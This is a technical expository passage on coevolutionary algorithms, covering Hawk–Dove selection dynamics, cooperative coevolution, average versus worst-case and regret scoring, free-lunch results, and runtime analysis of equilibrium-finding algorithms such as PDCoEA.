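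These results apply to games whose equilibrium is a mixture. If one strategy scores higher whatever the population looks like, all the rules in the table increase its share. The attractors of proportional selection are all Nash equilibria, but some games have no attractor, and in rock-paper-scissors proportional selection spirals away from the equal mixture. Even a good rule may miss the equilibrium somewhat, because real populations are finite. Ficici and Pollack's *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* discusses simulations by Fogel and colleagues in which finite populations departed significantly from the predicted equilibrium.

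In Hawk–Dove, the choice between truncation and proportional selection decides whether the population ends up near the equilibrium. A programmer could easily mistake this choice for a technical setting, because with a fixed fitness function both methods favour the same candidates and differ mainly in how fast they do it. Ficici and colleagues warn that researchers who use coevolution to model other systems may also find that their model's behaviour depends on a detail of selection they had not thought important.

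### A team that nobody can improve alone

Wiegand studied how long cooperative coevolutionary algorithms take to find a fixed optimum and how likely they are to find it. He concluded that in general they are not suited to this task, even though the parts of a team share one payoff, which might seem to guarantee a search for the best team.

A small invented game shows the difficulty. One population holds three types of aircraft wing and the other holds three types of engine. Each entry in the table is the quality of the aircraft that combines that wing and engine.

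| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wing 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wing 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wing 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4.33 |

The best aircraft combines wing 1 with engine 1. But if all types start equally common and the program scores each wing by its average over the engines, wing 2 scores highest. The engines have the same averages as the wings, so engine 2 scores highest in the other population. Under proportional selection, the share of wing 1 falls from 33% to 30%, then to 24%, and engine 1 declines at the same rate. Each decline speeds up the other, since wing 1 is useful only with engine 1.

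The populations settle on wing 2 with engine 2, which scores 8. Neither population can improve this score by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. With engine 2 in place, for example, wing 1 scores 0 and wing 3 scores 7. The better pair, which scores 12, is also a Nash equilibrium. The pair the populations reach depends on where they start. If only the first two types of each part are present, type 1 has the higher average score in both populations only when it makes up more than 40% of each.

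Wiegand describes the matter as one of optimization versus balance and suggests biasing the algorithm towards optimization, an idea he also pursued with Panait and Luke in 2003. The bias gives a part credit for what it could do with the right partner. In the aircraft game, the score could be

(1 − δ) × average over current partners + δ × payoff with the best partner,

where δ is between 0 and 1. At the start, wing 1 scores 4 + 8δ and wing 2 scores 5 + 3δ, so wing 1 moves ahead once δ is above 0.2. Its share then grows, and so does engine 1's, which raises wing 1's average as well.

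The bias depends on the payoff with the best partner, which in a real problem the program can only estimate from the partners it has tried. A wing therefore gets no credit for an ideal engine that has never appeared. A strong bias can also cause problems when two teams are equally good. If wing 2 with engine 2 also scored 12, then with δ = 1 both types would be rated equally in both populations, and the wings could settle on type 1 while the engines settled on type 2, a combination that scores 0.

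The unbiased result is not always a mistake. A manufacturer that has to fit whichever engine is in stock might well prefer wing 2, which works with two of the three engines. Wiegand proposes either modifying the algorithm to make it a better optimizer or giving it tasks that suit its dynamics, and he considers robustness as a possible goal. But the average over current partners is the wrong score for someone who wants the single best team.

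### When coevolution behaves like ordinary evolution

In some problems, scoring against other evolving candidates makes no difference. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* defines the hallmark of coevolution as this: the ranking of two individuals may change depending on who else is present. Luke and Wiegand (2002), in *Guaranteeing Coevolutionary Objective Measures*, asked when such an algorithm still has an underlying objective measure.

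When everyone in a single population plays everyone, two conditions together are enough to make coevolution select the same parents as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a fixed fitness function. Selection must use only the ranking of candidates, as truncation and tournaments do, and any two candidates must come in the same order against every opponent. If i outscores j against each opponent, it also has the higher average against any collection of them, so the ranking is the same in every population. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm could use that ranking as its fitness function, and with the same selection rule and random choices, it would pick the same parents every time.

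A simple payoff that meets the condition is G(i,j) = f(i) − f(j), where f is some measure of strength. Each candidate's average payoff is its own strength minus the population's average strength, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order. It does change the ratios between scores, which is why the argument requires selection by rank. Under proportional selection, the same candidates would have different relative numbers of offspring in different populations.

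If the order of two candidates reverses between opponents, no fixed ranking of them holds in every population. A large population made up mostly of one opponent favours whichever candidate does better against that opponent. Hawk–Dove, rock-paper-scissors and the aircraft game all contain such reversals.

The one-dimensional numbers game is in between. A 70 never does worse than a 60 against any opponent, but both beat a 50, so they score the same against it. In a single population where everyone plays everyone, this tie doesn't matter, because the 70 also plays the 60 and wins. With two populations, a 70 and a 60 in the same population never meet, so they can score the same against every opponent they face, which is what happens in disengagement. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether coevolution reduces to ordinary evolution depends on who plays whom as well as on the game.

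### One cause or several

In his dissertation, Ficici attributes cycling, loss of gradient and forgetting all to a lack of rigour about solution concepts. The algorithm implements a different solution concept from the one the programmer wants, and the programmer sees the difference as a malfunction.

The aircraft game fits this diagnosis well, because selection favors what the scoring rule rewards and changing the rule fixes the result. Hawk–Dove also fits if the programmer wants the Nash equilibrium. Truncation selection fails to reach that equilibrium even with perfect information about every payoff, so more computation wouldn't help.

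Disengagement is harder to explain this way. In the one-dimensional numbers game, 100 is best against every opponent, so it is a solution under all the main solution concepts. Noble's two runs differed in how many opponents each individual played, and the run with 15 opponents reached the maximum. The run with one opponent seems to have lacked information about that goal.

A rough way to separate the two kinds of failure is to put the desired solution into the population and see whether selection keeps it. If it doesn't, the algorithm has the wrong goal; otherwise, the difficulty was in finding the solution. In the game that produced specialists, a candidate with 10 on every dimension beats everyone else, so selection would favour it in any population. It is hard to reach because all-round improvements, like the candidate with ten 6s, lose to specialists. Hillis had a comparable problem with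 local optima when he used a fixed fitness function. In the aircraft game, by contrast, a few copies of wing 1 and engine 1 would soon disappear from a population dominated by type 2.

The check is imperfect because a small population can lose a good candidate by bad luck, and selection would keep wing 1 and engine 1 if the programmer inserted enough of them. But it gives a reason to hesitate before attributing all the failures to the goal. Ficici's defenders could reply that the run with one opponent implements some other concept, under which a population that is far enough ahead already counts as a solution. That reply would preserve the diagnosis only by fitting a concept to whatever the algorithm happens to do.

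Chance also affects what coevolution finds. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell report that 86 of 100 runs produced high-quality strategies when problem-solving strategies evolved together with training cases. The runs used the same scoring and selection methods, so a mismatch of goals can't by itself explain why some succeeded and others did not.

Other researchers have proposed different single causes. Cartlidge attributes the failures to scoring individuals only relative to each other. Relative scoring is necessary for these failures but not sufficient, since the successful run of the numbers game also used it. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes them to the lack of an evaluation reference that is stable yet keeps improving. Such a reference would help with forgetting and drifting opponents, but it would still have to measure candidates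 by some standard, and choosing that standard raises Ficici's question again.

Ficici's diagnosis seems right for failures in which selection discards what the programmer wanted, but it seems overstated as an explanation of all failures. Cartlidge's experiments also suggest that failures have several causes. Reduced virulence was designed to address disengagement, and he combined it with methods for maintaining diversity to counteract mediocre stability and over-specialisation.

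### What a cycling run implements

A population that never settles may still implement a solution concept in its long-run averages. Under strong Boltzmann selection in Hawk–Dove, for example, the population alternates between 7% and 93% hawks, which average to 50%, the equilibrium share. The best-reply procedure on the four-learner matrix produced a similar match only because the payoffs were symmetrical, but the match here doesn't depend on such symmetry.

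Each generation, Boltzmann selection multiplies the ratio of hawks to doves by e^(β × advantage), where the advantage is the average score of a hawk minus that of a dove. Over a complete cycle the ratio returns to its starting value, so the advantages must add up to zero. In the original game the advantage is 1 − 2h, which averages zero only if the share of hawks, h, averages one half. When a hawk gets 4 against a dove, the advantage is 2 − 3h, so h must average two-thirds, which is again the equilibrium share. In every game of this type, h averages its equilibrium value over a complete cycle as long as both strategies survive.

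Truncation does not have this property. Its cycle of 20%, 40%, 80% and 60% also averages 50%, but with the altered payoffs truncation produced a population of only hawks.

So the strongly selected population can be said to implement Nash equilibrium, provided the programmer outputs an average over many generations. The last generation alone is 7% or 93% hawks, and neither is close to the equilibrium's even mixture. Members of the population also earn less over the cycle than they would at equilibrium. Their average payoff is about 1.99 when hawks are rare and 0.27 when hawks are common, or 1.13 over the cycle, compared with 1.5 at the even mixture.

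Hofbauer and Sigmund, in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe a close connection between dynamics of this general kind and Nash equilibrium, which they call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. But Skyrms, in *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, argues that how much an equilibrium explains depends on the underlying dynamics, and that equilibrium is no longer the central explanatory concept once those dynamics are considered. In the alternating population, the equilibrium correctly gives the long-run share of hawks, but not the make-up of any one generation or its members' payoffs.

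## Scoring one agent by its average or by its worst result

A programmer who wants to choose the goal deliberately can start with one of the two solution concepts that rank learners by a single number. Maximum expected utility uses the average payoff, U, and best worst case uses the lowest payoff, W:

U(L) = Σ_T P(T) G(L,T)

W(L) = min_T G(L,T)

Here P(T) is the probability of meeting test T. In U, a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another, but in W, good results on other tests can't make up for the worst one.

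### The choice of tests to average over

Maximum expected utility depends on the choice of P. In the four-learner matrix, replacing t3 with three variants put C ahead of A. Listing t3 just twice has the same effect, as the table shows.

| Learner | t1 | t2 | t3 | Average | Average with t3 listed twice | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
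| C | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5.25 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.5 | 3 |

The extra copy of t3 makes C the winner instead of A, but the other solution concepts give the same answers. Each learner's lowest payoff is unchanged, so B still has the best worst case. The copy doesn't change which learners dominate which, so the Pareto front is still A, B and C. The learners' equilibrium is still an even mixture of A and C, and the test side's probability for t3 can be split between the two copies in any proportion.

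Let w be the total probability of t3, with the rest split evenly between t1 and t2. A averages 9(1 − w) and C averages 1.5 + 7.5w, so A wins when w is below 5/11, or about 45%. A therefore wins when each test is listed once, which puts w at 33%, but listing t3 twice raises w to 50% and makes C the winner.

When the tests evolve, P changes from one generation to the next. As the populations cycle between A and C, the share of t3 rises above 45% and falls below it again. Selection in each generation acts on an average over the current P, so that average keeps changing too.

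A simple way to keep P fixed is to draw a fresh random sample of tests from it each time. Popovici describes random sampling as a basic approach that sometimes works. If a learner passes 80% of all tests, its score on 64 random tests will typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the learner that earned it. Suppose 100 learners each pass exactly half of all tests, and their results are independent. The best score among them on 64 tests will average about 66%. Popovici therefore says that an unbiased estimate of the chosen learner's quality requires tests that the search has not used.

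### Four scoring rules on the Majority Function

Yo and de Jong's experiment with rules for a ring of nine cells, a problem known as the Majority Function, also shows how well an evolving set of tests can stand in for a uniform average over all 512. Their coevolutionary runs lasted 200 generations and compared four ways of scoring both populations:

- Average score gives a rule the share of current patterns it solves, and a pattern the share of current rules that fail on it.
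- Weighted score gives a rule more credit for solving a pattern that few other rules solve.
- Average informativeness is 70% average score and 30% credit for distinctions. A test makes a distinction when it gives one learner a higher payoff than another.
- Weighted informativeness is the same, except that a distinction earns less if many tests make it.

Weighting distinctions reduces the credit given to duplicate tests. In the four-learner matrix, t3 is the only test that puts C above A, so it gets full credit for that distinction. If the test population held two copies of t3, each would get half the credit. Tests therefore gain less advantage in selection when others like them are common, which may help keep the population varied.

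The correlation between subjective and objective fitness started high for all four methods because the first patterns were a random sample of the 512. It fell as the patterns evolved away from that sample. Weighted informativeness kept the highest correlation throughout and produced the best rules. Per generation, it improved them as fast as the ordinary evolutionary algorithm that scored every rule on all 512 patterns, while the other three methods were slower.

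In this problem, selecting for the average score over current tests did worst on both measures, so it was the least effective of the four ways to raise the average over all tests.

The statistical evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. Yo and de Jong report p-values as small as 10⁻⁸⁰ from only ten runs per method. They averaged the ten runs and then paired two methods generation by generation, treating the generations as separate observations. But each population closely resembles the one before it, so 200 generations carry far less information than 200 independent runs. The general pattern held when they repeated the experiment with rings of 7 and 11 cells, although with 11 cells the best rules from the other three methods did not differ significantly in quality.

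The results differed on a second problem, in which the learners were program trees that had to tell whether a string of six bits contained an odd number of ones. Weighted informativeness was again the best of the four coevolutionary methods, but the ordinary evolutionary algorithm beat all of them, and the correlations showed no significant pattern. Yo and de Jong suggest that using the same settings for both populations didn't suit a problem with trees on one side and bit strings on the other. They also note that the starting trees were small, so they were not a random sample of all programs, and that earlier researchers had already tuned the ordinary method for this task. They did not test these explanations. The parity result is a reason not to count on coevolution to reduce the number of encounters needed on a new problem.

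None of the four scoring rules guarantees progress towards the highest average, but an archive method called MaxSolve does if the search supplies enough variety.

### Why the worst result is hard to measure

A random sample of tests from P gives an unbiased estimate of a learner's average payoff. The lowest payoff in the sample can overestimate the learner's worst result but never underestimate it. In the matrix, A's lowest observed payoff is 9 until A meets t3, and then it is 0.

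The difference matters most when there are many tests. With 65,536 equally weighted tests, one untried test can change a learner's average by at most 1/65,536 of the payoff range, but it can change the worst result by the whole range. If a sorting network fails on exactly one of the 65,536 sequences, a random sample of 64 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of including that sequence. More testing can lower a learner's worst observed score but never raise it, so comparing worst scores between learners that have faced different numbers of tests tends to favour those that have faced the fewest.

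Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), point out that a program must try every possible reply to a move to guarantee that the move's worst outcome is better than the worst possible payoff. They also note that rejecting a move can take far fewer encounters. In the matrix, it takes three encounters to establish that B never scores below 4. After that, one encounter is enough to reject each rival: A scores 0 on t3, C scores 0 on t1, and D scores 3 on t1. If the program happens to pick the right tests, it therefore needs only six of the twelve possible encounters to find that B has the highest worst score.

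In *New Approaches to Coevolutionary Worst-Case Optimization*, Branke and Rosenbusch (2008) consider users who care only about the worst case because a bad outcome could mean death or bankruptcy. Finding the tests that give a candidate its worst result is itself a search problem. Running a separate search for every candidate may take too much computation. Coevolving a single population of tests for all the candidates takes less.

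### How to reward a hard test

Branke and Rosenbusch work with costs instead of payoffs. Candidates s evolve to lower a cost F(s,t), tests t evolve to raise it, and the solution is the candidate whose highest cost over all tests is lowest. The classical maximin method scores tests the opposite way, by the lowest cost that any current candidate has on them, so a test scores well only if every current candidate has a high cost on it.

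In their example with six candidates and six tests, the best candidate has a highest cost of 8, which it incurs on the fourth test. A poor candidate, whose highest cost is 13, has a cost of only 2 on that test. The maximin method therefore gives the fourth test a score of 2, tied for the lowest of the six. Selection will probably discard it, so the next generation of candidates will not face the test that matters most for judging the current best candidate.

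They compared this method with five others. One, due to Jensen, ranks the tests separately for each candidate and scores a test by the highest rank it gets from any of them. The other four are new, and choose the surviving tests one at a time:

- Worst Case goes through the candidates from best to worst and keeps the hardest test for each.
- Average Greedy keeps the tests that preserve as much as possible of the candidates' known worst costs.
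- Distance Greedy keeps the tests that leave the best candidate furthest ahead of its closest rivals.
- Ranking Greedy keeps the tests that best preserve the ranking of the candidates.

In the experiments, candidates and tests were single numbers. In each generation, 10 parents of each kind produced 20 offspring, and the best 10 of the 30 survived. Every method scored candidates by their worst cost over the current tests, and the methods differed only in how they scored tests. Branke and Rosenbusch ran each method 400 times on two cost functions. In both, the worst test for any candidate s is t = s, and the best candidate is s = 0. Branke and Rosenbusch used this knowledge to measure progress, but the algorithms could not use it.

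The first function is F₁(s,t) = 2st − t². If the tests are at 0, the function's value is 0 for every candidate, so moving away from the optimum doesn't improve a candidate's result. All the methods reached the optimum, but the maximin method was slower than the new ones, and Jensen's method needed a larger population.

The second function, in a simplified but equivalent form, is

F₂(s,t) = s² + s sin(3s) − 3|s − t| − (s − t) sin(3(s − t)).

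If the tests are at 0, a candidate at s has a cost of s² − 3|s|. A candidate at 0 then has a cost of 0, but one at 1.5 has a cost of −2.25, so it looks better. Its true worst cost is about 0.78, which only a test near 1.5 would reveal. The tests then evolve towards 1.5, and the candidates gain by moving away again. Branke and Rosenbusch report that the candidates mostly circled the optimum with the tests following them.

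No method converged on this function. Average Greedy and Ranking Greedy came closest, followed by Distance Greedy and Jensen's method. Worst Case did very well for a few generations and then suddenly deteriorated. Branke and Rosenbusch attribute this to a handful of tests having become the worst case for every candidate, so that the method filled the remaining places at random. The maximin method ended with worse candidates than the random ones it started from.

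Even so, the correlation between apparent and true quality in generation 100 was 0.73 under the maximin method, compared with 0.89 for Average Greedy and 0.90 for Ranking Greedy. A scoring rule can rank the members of a population fairly well while the population moves the wrong way.

Changing the size of mutations also helped. With the candidates' mutation step fixed at 0.5, the best results came when the tests' step was slightly more than double that. Branke and Rosenbusch reason that tests have to overtake the candidates to drive them back towards 0, and that larger steps make overtaking more likely. Raising the candidates' step to the same level made the results worse.

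In F₂, unlike the other function, the candidate with the best worst case is not part of an equilibrium of individual strategies. The same is true of B in the four-learner matrix. B scores at least 4 against every test, but against any single test either A or C scores 9. If the test population converges on one test, even selection by worst result will discard B. B stays ranked first only if the test population retains t3 and at least one other test.

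Branke and Rosenbusch tested only two artificial functions whose inputs are single numbers, and they say their results need confirming on more problems. Theoretical work also suggests that performance depends heavily on the problem. *Runtime analysis of competitive co-evolutionary algorithms for maximin optimisation* gives one case in which a simple coevolutionary algorithm finds the solution in polynomial expected time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and others in which it needs exponential time.

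### A test that everyone fails

Learners can tie on their worst results even when those results are exact, as with sorting networks too short to sort every sequence. A single test can cause such a tie. Suppose the four-learner matrix also had a test t0 on which every learner scores 0. For water networks, this might be an earthquake that destroys all the pumps. Every learner's lowest payoff would then be 0, so all four would be solutions under best worst case, including D, which B dominates.

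The averages fall by a quarter, but their order and the Pareto front stay the same. Nash equilibrium has the same problem as the worst case, because the test side can always play t0, which makes every learner an equally good reply.

Minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, avoids this problem by comparing each payoff with the best that any learner achieves on the same test. The regret of learner L on test T is

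R(L,T) = max_{L′} G(L′,T) − G(L,T),

and the solution is the learner whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoffs on t1, t2 and t3 are all 9, and the best on t0 is 0, which gives these regrets:

| Learner | t1 | t2 | t3 | t0 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Under minimax regret, B is the solution, as it was under best worst case before t0 was added. An impossible test doesn't affect minimax regret because no agent could have done better on it.

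The two rules had to agree in the original matrix because the best payoff was 9 on every test. Each regret was therefore 9 minus the payoff, so the learner with the highest minimum payoff also had the smallest maximum regret. The rules can disagree when the best payoff differs between tests, as they do in another invented example, which also shows a drawback of regret.

| Learner | T1 | T2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
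| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |

With only X and Y available, X has the best worst case and Y has the smallest maximum regret. Adding Z raises the best payoff on T1 from 6 to 10 and Y's maximum regret to 7, so X now has the smallest maximum regret. The preference between X and Y has reversed, even though their payoffs haven't changed and Z isn't chosen. Adding a learner can't reverse the order of two others under the average or the worst case, because those scores depend only on each learner's own payoffs.

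One can defend the reversal by arguing that Z's result on T1 shows Y's result there to be poor compared with what was possible. This defence is weaker if the user could never deploy Z, for instance because it is too expensive. Under minimax regret, the set of learners that count as alternatives is part of the goal, much as the distribution of tests is under maximum expected utility.

Regret is also harder to measure than the worst payoff because it depends on the best payoff available on each test, which a search can only estimate from the learners it has found so far. A new test or a new rival can raise a learner's largest known regret, and nothing can lower it. Some training methods for reinforcement learning agents nonetheless use estimates of regret to choose training environments.

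### Free lunches

Measuring an agent's average or worst result can take many encounters, so it would be useful to know whether some algorithms use a limited number of encounters better than others. For ordinary optimization, the no-free-lunch theorems show that any two algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Performance here is measured by the values the algorithms find.

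Wolpert and Macready show that the result fails when coevolution has to produce a champion, a single learner that will face an opponent after training. The champion's quality depends partly on encounters that the search never ran, so two algorithms can collect the same results and still differ in how well they choose the champion.

Their example has two moves for the player, two replies for the opponent, and payoffs of either ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. The search has tested both moves against the second reply, and move 1 scored ½ while move 2 scored 1. Four of the 16 functions are consistent with these results. In all four, move 1's worst payoff is ½. Move 2's worst payoff is ½ or 1, depending on its payoff against the untested first reply, so it averages ¾ if the four functions are equally likely. After the same two encounters, an algorithm that outputs move 2 therefore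 has a higher average worst payoff than one that outputs move 1.

The choice of encounters also affects how well a search does. Wolpert and Macready compare two searches in a game with n moves, n replies to each move and a budget of n encounters. One search tries every reply to a single move, and the other tries one reply to each move. Both then output the move with the highest expected worst payoff given what they have found. If payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and n = 10, their formulas give an average worst payoff of 0.123 for the first search, 0.100 for the second, and 0.091 for a player who has seen no results. The first search does better on average because a move's worst payoff depends on all ten replies, and one good result gives little information about the other nine. It does not do better on every payoff function.

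These advantages also appear outside the worst case. Wolpert and Macready repeat the 16-function example with opponents who know only some of the payoffs, and move 2 still leads by ¼. Popovici reports that later work established free lunches for other solution concepts, including the highest total payoff, which ranks learners the same way as the uniform average. *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2009) examines the Pareto front. But Wolpert and Macready argue that the no-free-lunch result still holds where coevolution produces no champion, as in biology.

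Popovici gives an example in which candidates are scored by their total penalty and an untested candidate is, on average, a better output than the only tested one. There are three candidates, a, b and c, and two tests, each of which gives a penalty of 0 or 1. The search has run one encounter, in which a received a penalty of 1. If all payoff functions are equally likely, a's expected total is 1.5, while b and c each have an expected total of 1. With one more encounter available, testing b or c leads to an expected total of 0.75 for the best output, compared with 1 for testing a again.

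Popovici calls the usual output rule greedy because it returns the candidate with the best average on the tests it has faced. In her example, this rule would return candidate a.

The right output also depends on the solution concept, even when the results are the same. Suppose that in a search on the four-learner matrix, B has scored 4 on all three tests, while A has scored 9 on t1 and hasn't been tried on the other two. Suppose the programmer considers every payoff from 0 to 9 equally likely on the untried tests, independently of one another. A's expected average is then (9 + 4.5 + 4.5)/3 = 6, which beats B's 4. But the lower of two random payoffs between 0 and 9 is 3 on average, so A's expected worst result is 3, below B's 4, and B is the better output if the worst case matters. An algorithm that chose its encounters well can therefore still return the wrong learner if its last step applies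 the wrong solution concept.

The main weakness of these results is the assumption that all payoff functions are equally likely. Under this assumption, a candidate's result on one test gives no information about its results on other tests or about the results of similar candidates. Evolutionary search relies on such information because it looks for good candidates among altered copies of earlier good ones. In a real problem, a valve placement that has survived a hundred generations and then fails one test is probably still better than an untested random placement.

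A programmer could replace the uniform assumption with a more realistic one, but the calculations may be impractical. Popovici describes work, some of it with Winston, on algorithms that choose their encounters and outputs optimally for a given budget. She notes that computing the expected qualities exactly can require too much computation, although a program can sometimes tell which candidate has the better expected quality without computing either value.

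## Nash equilibrium as the goal of search

The average and the worst result each rate one learner at a time. Nash equilibrium applies to a pair of strategies, one for each side, and the test is whether either side could gain by changing alone. If the first player chooses x and gets f₁(x,y), while the second chooses y and gets f₂(x,y), then (x\*,y\*) is an equilibrium when

- f₁(x\*,y\*) ≥ f₁(x,y\*) for every x, and
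- f₂(x\*,y\*) ≥ f₂(x\*,y) for every y.

The strategies may be mixed, in which case the payoffs are expected payoffs. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if the players can mix strategies, but many games, including the four-learner matrix and rock-paper-scissors, have none when each player must use a single strategy.

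### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a zero-sum game, let v = G(p,q) be the payoff at an equilibrium (p,q). The equilibrium condition is

G(p′,q) ≤ v ≤ G(p,q′) for every p′ and q′.

The right-hand inequality means that p scores at least v against any tests. The left-hand inequality means that no mixture of learners scores more than v against q, so no mixture can guarantee more than v. The equilibrium mixture p therefore has the best possible guarantee, v, which is called the value of the game.

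A single learner is a mixture that gives that learner probability 1, so it can't guarantee more than v and often guarantees less. In the four-learner matrix, B guarantees 4, while an even mixture of A and C guarantees 4.5. A and C each have a worst result of 0, but A gets it on t3 and C gets it on t1. A test chosen without knowledge of which learner was drawn can't exploit both weaknesses at once.

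This advantage depends on keeping the draw secret. If the test side sees the draw before it replies, it can hold A to 0 with t3 and C to 0 with t1. The mixture then guarantees only 0, and B is the better choice.

Some zero-sum games have an equilibrium in individual strategies. In these games, the equilibrium learner guarantees the game's value v by itself, so it also has the best worst case, and the two solution concepts select the same learners.

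### Mixtures and multiple equilibria

When Nash equilibrium is the goal, the solution is usually a mixture, which assigns a probability to each strategy. Linear programming can find these probabilities for a zero-sum game whose payoff matrix is small enough to write down. The task is harder outside zero-sum games. Benford and Lehre note that computing a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. A coevolutionary algorithm also needs to store the mixture, since its current population may not represent it well. An archive called Nash memory stores one explicitly, and policy-space response oracles do something similar in reinforcement learning.

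All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and a learner strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with a test strategy from any other. The learner's guaranteed expected payoff is therefore the same whichever equilibrium the search finds.

In games that aren't zero-sum, equilibria can have different payoffs, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. In the aircraft game, both sides get 12 at the best equilibrium, wing 1 with engine 1, but only 8 at wing 2 with engine 2. In a third equilibrium, each side plays type 1 with probability 0.4 and type 2 with probability 0.6, for an average of 4.8. Combining wing 1 from the first equilibrium with engine 2 from the second gives an aircraft that scores 0.

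Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for choosing among equilibria. An obvious rule is to prefer an equilibrium that is better for every player, which picks out the best aircraft. The rule doesn't help when different players do better in different equilibria. Suppose hawks and doves evolve in two populations that meet only each other, with the original Hawk–Dove payoffs. One equilibrium has hawks in the first population and doves in the second, with payoffs of 3 and 1, and another has the reverse. An even mixture in both populations is also an equilibrium, but it gives each a payoff of only 1.5. So outside zero-sum games, a programmer who chooses Nash equilibrium as the solution concept may still have to specify which equilibrium to search for.

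The search method may also influence which equilibrium it finds. Rezaee (2026), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, considers games with several stages, where conventional methods can stop at a local equilibrium. One of Rezaee's algorithms evolves each player's strategies against the best ones found so far for the other players. If the algorithm converges and each player's search has found a best reply, the result is an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one for any player.

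Rezaee claims that such algorithms are less likely to get trapped, but supports this with two small numerical examples and no proofs. In one example, the evolved strategies closely matched those from dynamic programming, a conventional method. Rezaee also says that the conventional solution sometimes failed the equilibrium condition while the evolved ones met it more robustly, which is hard to reconcile with a close match.

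### How long it takes to find an equilibrium

Runtime analysis uses proofs to establish how long a search takes as the problem grows. Per Kristian Lehre's *Runtime analysis of competitive co-evolutionary algorithms for maximin optimisation* (2022) began this work for competitive coevolution with populations. The programmer fixes a target set of strategy pairs, and the runtime is the number of new pairs the algorithm produces before one population contains the first member of a target pair and the other contains the second. This definition suits equilibria in individual strategies but doesn't cover the case where the population as a whole is supposed to represent a mixture of strategies.

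Lehre's test problem is a zero-sum game called Bilinear. Each strategy is a string of n bits, and only the numbers of ones matter, X for the first player and Y for the second. Apart from a constant, the first player's payoff is

(X − βn)(Y − αn),

where α and β are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is at X = βn and Y = αn. If X is anything else, the second player can make the payoff negative.

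Suppose n = 100 and the equilibrium is at X = 5 and Y = 95. Random strings have about 50 ones, so X and Y both start near 50 and the payoff is about 45 × (−45). Both players gain by removing ones. Once X falls below 5, the second player gains by adding ones, and Y climbs towards 95. If Y overshoots, the first player gains by adding ones too. The search can easily keep circling the equilibrium in this way without reaching it.

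Lehre's algorithm compares pairs of strategies rather than individuals. With g as the first player's payoff, the pair (x₁,y₁) dominates (x₂,y₂) if

g(x₁,y₂) ≥ g(x₁,y₁) ≥ g(x₂,y₁).

Pairwise dominance is the equilibrium condition with a single alternative for each player, so a pair that dominates every other pair is an equilibrium. Unlike Pareto dominance, it can form cycles. In the four-learner matrix, (A,t1) dominates (C,t1), which dominates (C,t3), which dominates (A,t3), which dominates (A,t1).

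The algorithm, PDCoEA, draws two pairs of strategies at random from the populations. It keeps the first pair if it dominates the second, and otherwise keeps the second. It then copies the chosen strategies with occasional bit flips, and repeats the whole process until it has filled both populations of the next generation.

Lehre proves that PDCoEA gets close to the equilibrium of Bilinear in polynomial time when α is large, β is small and the settings are suitable. With the smallest population the theorem allows, the time bound grows like n(log n)³. For comparison, a player with 100 bits has about 10³⁰ strategies, too many to try them all.

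The bound is a poor guide to how long a practical run would take. For 100 bits, the theorem requires at least 9,200 strategies in each population and a mutation rate so low that fewer than one copy in 80 changes at all. It also covers only approximate solutions. Lehre attributes these restrictions on the problem to the method of proof, and reports that in experiments PDCoEA found the exact equilibrium for any α and β. But some limit on the mutation rate is unavoidable, because above a certain rate the algorithm needs exponential time on any problem.

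Later papers, which Benford and Lehre survey, extend the theory to other classes of game, including symmetric zero-sum games, games like Nim in which both players have the same moves available, test-based problems with only two outcomes, and potential games. Potential games needn't be zero-sum, but a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing strategy. The theory still has gaps. For example, *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies coevolution to games in which players learn payoffs only by playing, but leaves the analysis of its algorithm's runtime to future research.

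### Finding an equilibrium and then losing it

A runtime theorem covers only the time until the equilibrium first appears. In *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms*, Lehre and Lin (2024) show what can happen afterwards. They study RLS-PD, an algorithm that keeps one pair of strategies, makes a small random change, and accepts the new pair if it dominates the old one.

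On a slightly altered Bilinear game with α and β close to ½, RLS-PD finds the equilibrium in an expected time of at most order n^1.5. The chance of taking r times as long falls exponentially with r. But the algorithm then moves away from the equilibrium, reaching a distance of order √n in an expected time of at most order n, which is a smaller bound than the one for finding it.

This happens because the equilibrium isn't strict. When Y = αn, the first player can add or remove a one without changing the payoff, and RLS-PD accepts ties. Once the first player takes such a step, the second can exploit it, and the two start to cycle again.

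The positive half of the result is also limited because it covers equilibria near ½, which are close to where the search begins. A random string has about n/2 ones, with deviations of order √n. Lehre and Lin ran 1,000 simulations with 1,000-bit strings for each of five positions of the equilibrium, four of them well away from the centre. Very long runs were rare in all five, so they conjectured that the theorem holds more widely.

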